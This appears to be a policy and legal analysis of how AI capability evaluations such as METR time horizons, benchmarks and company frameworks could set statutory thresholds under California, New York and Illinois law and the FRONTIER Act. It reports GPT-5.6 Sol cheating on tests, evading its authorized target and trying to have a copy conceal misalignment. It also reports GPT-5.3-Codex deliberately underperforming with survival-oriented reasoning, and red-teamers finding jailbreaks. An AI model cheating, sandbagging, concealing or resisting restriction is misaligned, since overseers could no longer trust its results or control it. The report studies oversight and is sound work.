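The research organization METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts. The last column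 applies a hypothetical legal threshold of 40 hours, one working week.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Mark them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

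METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. A 40-hour threshold would be a poor choice in any case, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

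Each treatment can be defended. A model that copies the answer has not done the task, so a failing mark seems fair. But it may have been able to do the task honestly, which is a reason to discard the attempt. Finding a hidden test suite also takes skill similar to hacking, which is a reason to count the attempt as a pass. The choice should depend on what the law is trying to prevent. Under METR's standard method, a model that breaks the rules more often gets a lower score and is more likely to fall outside the law, which is awkward if the threshold concerns loss of control.

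Cheating in a test might also raise the question of whether the developer must report it. The three state laws exclude deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but METR designed its tasks to measure software skills, so the exclusion would not clearly apply. To be reportable, the deception would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and stealing the answer to a programming task probably falls well short of that.

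Any rule for handling cheating depends on someone detecting it first. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and decide the scores. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A company contesting its classification would have good reason to ask for the transcripts and the reviewers' decisions.

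METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A regulator applying a statute that specifies 40 hours has to produce a reliable number, which an expert does not need for that kind of judgment.

### How often the model must succeed

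METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. At 80 percent reliability, the figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A one-hour legal threshold would therefore cover the model if it used the 50 percent success rate, but not if it used the 80 percent rate.

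Both figures come from one curve, which METR fits to a model's successes and failures. In METR's formula, the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a *β* of about 0.58. On the same curve, its horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90 percent reliability and about 52 hours at 20 percent. It would therefore cross the 40-hour threshold if the required success rate were 20 percent.

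These last two numbers are extrapolations rather than measurements. METR (2026), written by one of the original METR study's main authors, cautions that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

The American definitions of catastrophic risk do not specify how reliable a model's "expert-level assistance" must be. A sensible rate would depend on how much the attacker loses by failing. An attacker who can try a software exploit ten times unnoticed, with an independent 20 percent chance each time, has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance per attempt would need to be higher if each failure wasted a month's work and scarce materials.

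Repeated attempts may also help less than this arithmetic suggests. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent average would overstate an attacker's chance of succeeding by retrying the tasks that the model always failed.

### Error near the cut-off

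METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author admits having "no idea" whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals for earlier models were narrower but still wide. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

With a four-hour threshold, the best estimate puts Opus 4.5 inside the class. But a regulator could not show with 95 percent confidence that the model was above four hours, and a provider could not show that it was below. The result would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. The AI Act's compute presumption puts that burden on the provider, while the American texts have no threshold of this kind.

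A relative test reduces the problem somewhat. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so the error in a comparison between two models is a bit smaller than the error in either one's score. Even so, the METR author thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier, 10 percent above the previous best or 20 percent above it. Under a strict reading of "match or exceed", whether a model meets the threshold would depend on whether it is just below the previous best or just above it.

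Confidence intervals also don't account for mistakes in the method. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical model that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). If a legal threshold were set at ten hours, the correction could have moved a model from 11.5 hours to 9.2, below the threshold, without a new test. The provider would want to know whether the model had ever belonged in the regulated class, and whether the provider could still be penalized for ignoring a duty in February, before the correction.

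The choice of tasks can matter more than such a mistake. METR's main estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose contents are public. Leaving them out is a reasonable precaution, since a developer might have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on five research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, and these account for nearly all of the gap.

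If a statute set its threshold by METR's 50 percent horizon, a developer could take a model below the threshold by making it better, which would be a serious defect. In one check, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which would put it below a ten-hour threshold. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. The benchmark formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed doesn't have this defect. All its weights are positive, so a higher score on any test raises the total.

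METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, and the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. The method is good enough to show progress over several years, during which horizons have grown by orders of magnitude. A legal threshold requires it to distinguish between two models with similar horizons, which is much harder.

### Safeguards on or off

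After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra never did in the test. The comparison shows a large change in the model's behavior if Astra also ran without safeguards, but OpenAI's wording leaves that unclear. If Astra had safeguards, they may explain some of the difference.

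Tests without safeguards are better evidence of what a model can do, but what the public can get from it is better measured with the safeguards on. Large developers need both kinds of test in California, New York and Illinois, because their frameworks must cover how they assess dangerous capabilities and the mitigations they use. Only tests without safeguards should count when deciding whether a model falls in the European class, given the Commission's position that safeguards do not exempt a model.

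Two testers who both report results "without safeguards" may have tested quite different systems, because the phrase can mean several things. A developer can switch off a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers, without changing the model. If the developer has also trained the model to refuse such requests, the refusals remain, and removing them takes more training. METR had access to the final version of Sol and to what it calls a "railfree" version.

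### When a low score proves little

A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability, that the testers did too little to draw it out, or that the model held back. Only a lack of capability is a good reason to exempt a model from the law. OpenAI alleged that testers did too little to draw out its own model's capability on ARC-AGI-3. To hold back, a model would have to recognize that it is being tested and act on that knowledge.

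METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. This doesn't establish that Sol underperformed on purpose, and its cheating suggests that it was trying to score well, at least on the tasks where it cheated. But OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behavior at odds with its developer's intentions). A provider relying on low scores from such a model would have to explain why the scores are believable.

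METR found the misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A clean test result could then come from either a safe model or one that hides its misbehavior well, and a court could not tell which from the score.

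Other evidence can help show whether low scores reflect low ability. METR could read Sol's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI does not train against that text, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. Monitoring records from internal use can show whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot rule out successful evasion, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems. The developer holds most of this evidence, so a regulator may be unable to check a claim of low ability unless it has the power to demand that evidence.

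Independent testers depend on the developer too. METR examined Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

A reviewer can also find that a company has failed to prove its conclusion without finding that the conclusion is wrong. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. How much that matters legally depends on whether the company had to demonstrate safety or the regulator had to demonstrate danger.

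### Which risks common benchmarks test

A benchmark result can give a regulator no information about the risk in question, even when the model does not deliberately underperform and the test settings are ideal. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) measured how far widely used benchmarks cover the concerns behind the EU's rules. It used categories from the AI Act's accompanying Code of Practice, which lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate.

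The researchers reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They selected five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model then assigned the questions to the categories, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

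On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and another 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. The researchers found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most relevant to loss of control.

The finding of zero is plausible, because a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. It also covers only six question sets, none of which includes long agentic tasks like METR's. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety. The percentages also deserve some caution, because the language model may have put many bias questions in other categories. One of the six sets, the Bias Benchmark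 for QA, measures social bias and supplies 30 percent of all the questions, yet hallucination and unreliability together make up almost 93 percent of the average.

Under the AI Act, this gap matters more for assessing a model's risks than for classifying the model. Article 51 classifies models by high-impact capabilities in general, so a provider could defend a broad exam as an "appropriate" tool for classification. Once a model is in the class, the provider must assess its systemic risks, and a good result on the same exam would be almost no evidence that the model cannot evade oversight.

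### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Even a benchmark on the right subject may not predict what people can do with a model's help. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether that ability helps beginners do physical laboratory work.

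The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received high-level goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

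The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. A larger share of people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

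So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate decrease, no effect and a large increase.

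Policy discussions call this kind of benefit "uplift", and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much of it is meaningful. A lawyer could cite the trial for either side. The main outcome has the advantage of having been chosen before anyone saw the data, and it comes closest to the harm, since an attacker needs a finished virus. The later estimate uses more of the evidence but describes a single typical task. It would be a misuse of its 1.42 figure to multiply it by itself for three tasks, which gives almost 2.9, because the same statistical model estimated an increase of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

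The trial would not be enough for a regulator that had to prove that these models gave novices substantial uplift, or for a provider that had to prove that they did not, since the interval is still consistent with the models making success two and a half times as likely. "No significant difference" means that the trial did not detect an effect, and a trial this small could easily have missed one.

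The results are also a weak guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The laboratory made the work easier by supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, 40 percent of those with model access never uploaded an image, and developers have since released stronger models.

A control group with ordinary internet access fits fairly well with the FRONTIER Act's wording, which refers to assistance "not publicly available". To test the states' wording, "expert-level assistance", the trial would have needed a third group in which novices worked with a human expert, and it did not have one.

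## Capability thresholds set by developers and auditors under statute

California, New York and Illinois require each large frontier developer to write its own capability thresholds, test its models against them and follow what it has written. The developer therefore chooses the test harness, the scoring rules and the required success rate, which a legislature would have to settle in advance if it wrote a test score into law. The FRONTIER Act would copy this arrangement and add licensed outside organizations to judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards are good enough.

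### How a company's threshold becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the digest on CalMatters. New York and Illinois impose the same basic duty. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the framework to explain how the developer identifies the risk thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also explain how the developer assesses each model based on those thresholds, how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use, and how it involves a third party.

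Suppose a company called Larch writes that it will not release any model that scores above 60 percent on its virology test until an outside team has tried and failed to bypass the safeguards. Without a statute, Larch could break this promise and face only some bad publicity. Under SB 53, if a model scores 64 percent and Larch releases it without the outside test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty without proving that the model is dangerous. If Larch had written only that it "takes virology results into account" when deciding on a release, the same conduct would be very hard to punish. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

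Anthropic may have responded to this incentive. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stricter rules, and she describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. If she is right, the framework that California can enforce commits Anthropic to less than the voluntary policy does.

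The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The Under Secretary could use these to demand measurable thresholds, though the bill doesn't require it. The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

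### Catastrophic risk and the companies' "severe harm"

A framework's thresholds must identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", so the statutory definition of that term ought to determine what a company looks for. The table compares the definitions with the closest terms in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out capability levels and the safeguards each one requires.

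| | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "not publicly available", with cyber weapons added | Biological and chemical: meaningful help to novices beyond the tools of 2021 (High); help with highly dangerous novel threats, or production without human intervention (Critical) |
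| Autonomous attacks | Cyberattacks and certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight | Same | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets (High) or novel attacks on hardened ones (Critical) |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same | A subject of research, without High and Critical levels of its own |

OpenAI's financial figure for severe harm is at least a hundred times the statutory one. A model that could help somebody poison a reservoir and kill 300 people would pose a catastrophic risk under all four American texts, but the attack would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it chose a high standard to give the worst risks proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. The difference matters less for a capability that both definitions cover, such as teaching a novice to make a known pathogen,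 which could contribute to 300 deaths or 30,000. But OpenAI might have no threshold for a capability that could be used to kill hundreds of people but probably not thousands.

OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that neither statutory wording uses. Suppose a free model already explains how to make a certain toxin as well as a chemist could, and a company releases another model that does the same. The second model's help is still expert-level and goes beyond the tools of 2021, but the company could argue that that help is already publicly available.

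Another part of the federal definition supports the opposite reading. It excludes information publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", which implies that a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source. The two clauses don't contradict each other, because this exclusion covers information and the weapons clause covers assistance. But the drafters probably didn't intend a company to escape the definition because another company had already released something equally dangerous.

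### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI and Anthropic define the risk of AI accelerating AI research quite differently. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration of research. A sustained tripling would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

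The companies' thresholds are more alike for weapons. Anthropic separates a lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, from CB-2, which covers novel weapons. OpenAI similarly separates known threats from novel ones. Assessors must still judge what counts as novel, and they might disagree about whether a known virus with one altered gene is a new threat or a variation on an old one.

A threshold can also fail because the company doesn't run the test again. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. That score alone looks like a material increase in performance. When the Midas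 Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects from the timing, but doesn't prove, that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

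xAI tried a numerical threshold. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the episode shows where an enforcement case would go: both sides would agree on the score and argue about which models the sentence covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent.

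### "Treated as" High

Companies often assign a model a capability level without finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released on 5 February 2026, describes the model as the first OpenAI is "treating as" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High threshold but "cannot rule out the possibility". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

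OpenAI reached this position through three tests, each tied to a skill that it had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, test whether it can find and exploit vulnerabilities.
- CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, tests whether it can do so consistently.
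- Cyber Range, a set of 15 attacks on simulated networks, tests whether it can carry an operation through from start to finish.

OpenAI rates a model below High if it misses the pass mark on any of three tests, but passing all three does not establish that a model is High, because each test is limited. Capture-the-flag puzzles are isolated, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range networks are not defended the way a company would defend its own. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

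A narrow margin on one test may have separated GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. OpenAI doesn't publish the pass mark, but if CVE-Bench decided the classification, the mark lay between those scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three runs out of 102.

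The company also counts a refusal on biology tests as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 30 percent of questions on one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, so marking those as failures would have made it look much weaker than it was. If a model underperforms on purpose, the framework calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of its capabilities.

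These rules all make it easier for a model to count as dangerous, which is sensible for a safety test but creates a problem once the framework has legal force. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold. A company could argue that a model it treats as High as a precaution has not reached the threshold, and that the extra safeguards were voluntary. If a court accepted this argument, the company could choose whether its own classification binds it, but if the court rejected it, companies would have a reason to stop making precautionary classifications.

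At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that its assessment of Astra was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. The framework doesn't specify what the company must do between suspecting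 that a model is Critical and deciding that it is.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the February release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had taken effect in January. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

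The dispute is over one row of a table in the framework. For models with High cyber capability, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition stated. The column beside it describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track every other danger. By long-range autonomy, OpenAI means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

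The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, so High cyber capability alone is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI reads the two columns together and says the safeguards are required only if a model has both capabilities. In a system card note, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. The risk column describes two dangers, that criminals could use the model to scale up their attacks and that the model could subvert OpenAI from inside. The second arises only if the model can act on its own for long periods. The entry on long-range autonomy in another of the framework's tables also supports this reading. It requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any category, which makes most sense as a rule for models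 that have both long-range autonomy and such capabilities.

But the wording of the disputed row supports the Midas Project. The drafters made the safeguard conditional on large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as a condition in the same place. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, also listed High cyber capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said publicly that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed.

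If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI has little factual defense. In the system card, OpenAI describes a monitoring system for internal use that checks the model's work after the fact, and concedes that this system does not prevent harm well enough for a report on internal deployment risks. The admission also narrows the complaint, because the disputed safeguard concerns how OpenAI's own staff use the model, while press coverage focused on the public release.

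If OpenAI is right about the wording, the next question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company says it did not, based on "proxy evaluations" and the judgment of internal experts. It admits that it has no robust test for this capability and has relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project answers that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Some findings in the system card also support the critics. OpenAI writes that the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

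OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability without proof that it did, but took the lack of a reliable test for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The framework does not forbid this, but a company that applies the precautionary rule to only one condition can largely decide whether the safeguards apply. A framework that specified how to resolve doubt about each condition would have prevented this.

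### How a company may move its own line

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and not lie about it. OpenAI could have removed most of the grounds for the complaint by rewriting the disputed row before the release. The group's fallback argument was that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

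SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework every year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The FRONTIER Act would require the same. A note like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card would need no justification if it only explained what the framework had always meant, but it would count as a modification if it removed a safeguard that had applied until then.

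In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). By August 2026, it was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework because, it said, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked its work on stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute, which suggests that the company was accepting some loss of compute to tighten its practice.

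It is still awkward for a regulator when a company rewrites a threshold as a model gets close to it, because the company learns the most about the threshold just when it is most expensive to respect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, Anthropic nevertheless dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

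### One statutory standard and several verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to undergo an annual outside audit of whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor would have had to decide what the disputed row meant, while a verification organization could have skipped that question and judged whether it was acceptable for OpenAI to use the model internally with only the monitoring it had.

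Mitigation is acceptable under the bill if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If a model's anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion and it could contribute to a catastrophe costing $2 trillion, a simple expected-value calculation would make the mitigation acceptable when the chance of catastrophe is below 2.5 percent. Two verifiers applying this standard would reach opposite decisions if one estimated the chance at 1 percent and the other at 4 percent.

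The calculation also lets a more useful model carry more risk. If the benefits were $500 billion, the same model would pass with a 24 percent chance of the same catastrophe. Another reason to expect different answers from verifiers is that the bill doesn't prescribe a formula or say how to compare deaths with dollars, so a verifier could refuse to use this calculation.

Verifiers would also choose their own tests, because an applicant for a license submits a plan setting out "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex show how much that choice could matter. GPT-5.3-Codex and the older GPT-5.2-thinking both attempted 11 of the Cyber Range attacks, and the newer model solved ten while the older one solved seven. In simulated network attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company, the older model succeeded 100 percent of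 the time and the newer one 86 percent, although the two used different harnesses. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none. A verifier that relied on the Cyber Range could conclude that the model was clearly more dangerous than the older one, while a verifier that relied on CyScenarioBench could conclude that it was incapable of a realistic campaign.

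Verifiers could also disagree about the safeguards. Specialists hired to attack one of OpenAI's filters spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model to answer forbidden requests. OpenAI judged the remaining risk small enough, partly because such jailbreaks are hard to discover. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden cyber requests when the attacker could try each request up to 200 times. One verifier might want stronger filters because the jailbreak took only ten hours to develop. Another might trust OpenAI's account monitoring to catch an attacker making repeated attempts before they succeed.

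The bill narrows these differences somewhat. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate. Officials could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. However, the bill does not require verifiers to use the same test or specify whose conclusion prevails if two of them disagree about the same model.

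### The case for open methods, and the case against

The best reason for a statute not to specify the tests is that the state of the art changes faster than legislation. OpenAI added new Cyber Range scenarios for each of three releases between August 2025 and February 2026, and designed the latest ones to draw out different skills, such as evading defenses. A statute that had fixed the scenarios of early 2025 would include none of these additions. Gallagher credits Dean Ball, who defends SB 53's approach, with arguing that technologists should lead because policymakers cannot yet say what the best standards are. The bill's use of verifiers also resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. If the verifiers' errors are partly independent, several methods together will catch dangers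 that a single official test would miss.

That last benefit depends on more than one verifier examining the same model, but the bill requires only one, which the developer picks. A developer that knows which verifier uses the easier tests can choose that one, and verifiers that want customers have a reason to make their tests easier. Conflict-of-interest rules address a verifier's funding and personnel, but they don't stop a developer from choosing an honest verifier whose methods suit the developer.

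The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier loses its license if a model it approved turns out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers therefore have an incentive to put every doubt in writing. The threat is mostly administrative, though, because a licensed verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

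Gallagher objects that auditing achieves little if the standards lack substance. She argues that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. She contrasts this with company accounts in the United States, where a specialist body supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules. Her objection is strong against the state laws and the bill's compliance audit, but weaker against the verifiers, who would judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

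A compromise would let verifiers choose their own methods but require them all to run a small common set of tests and report the results in the same form. Officials could then tell whether two verifiers disagreed because the models differed or because the verifiers' methods did. The Under Secretary could probably add this to the minimum requirements for assessments without any change to the bill.

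### When deception during a test is a reportable incident

The same texts require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model; and certain deception by a model. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The deception clause, like its state counterparts, applies only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", so the purpose of an evaluation can determine whether deception counts as an incident.

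The exclusion exists so that testers can provoke bad behavior without filing a report each time they succeed. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, and recorded it reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo was testing for this behavior, so the exclusion applies and the finding belongs in a risk assessment instead.

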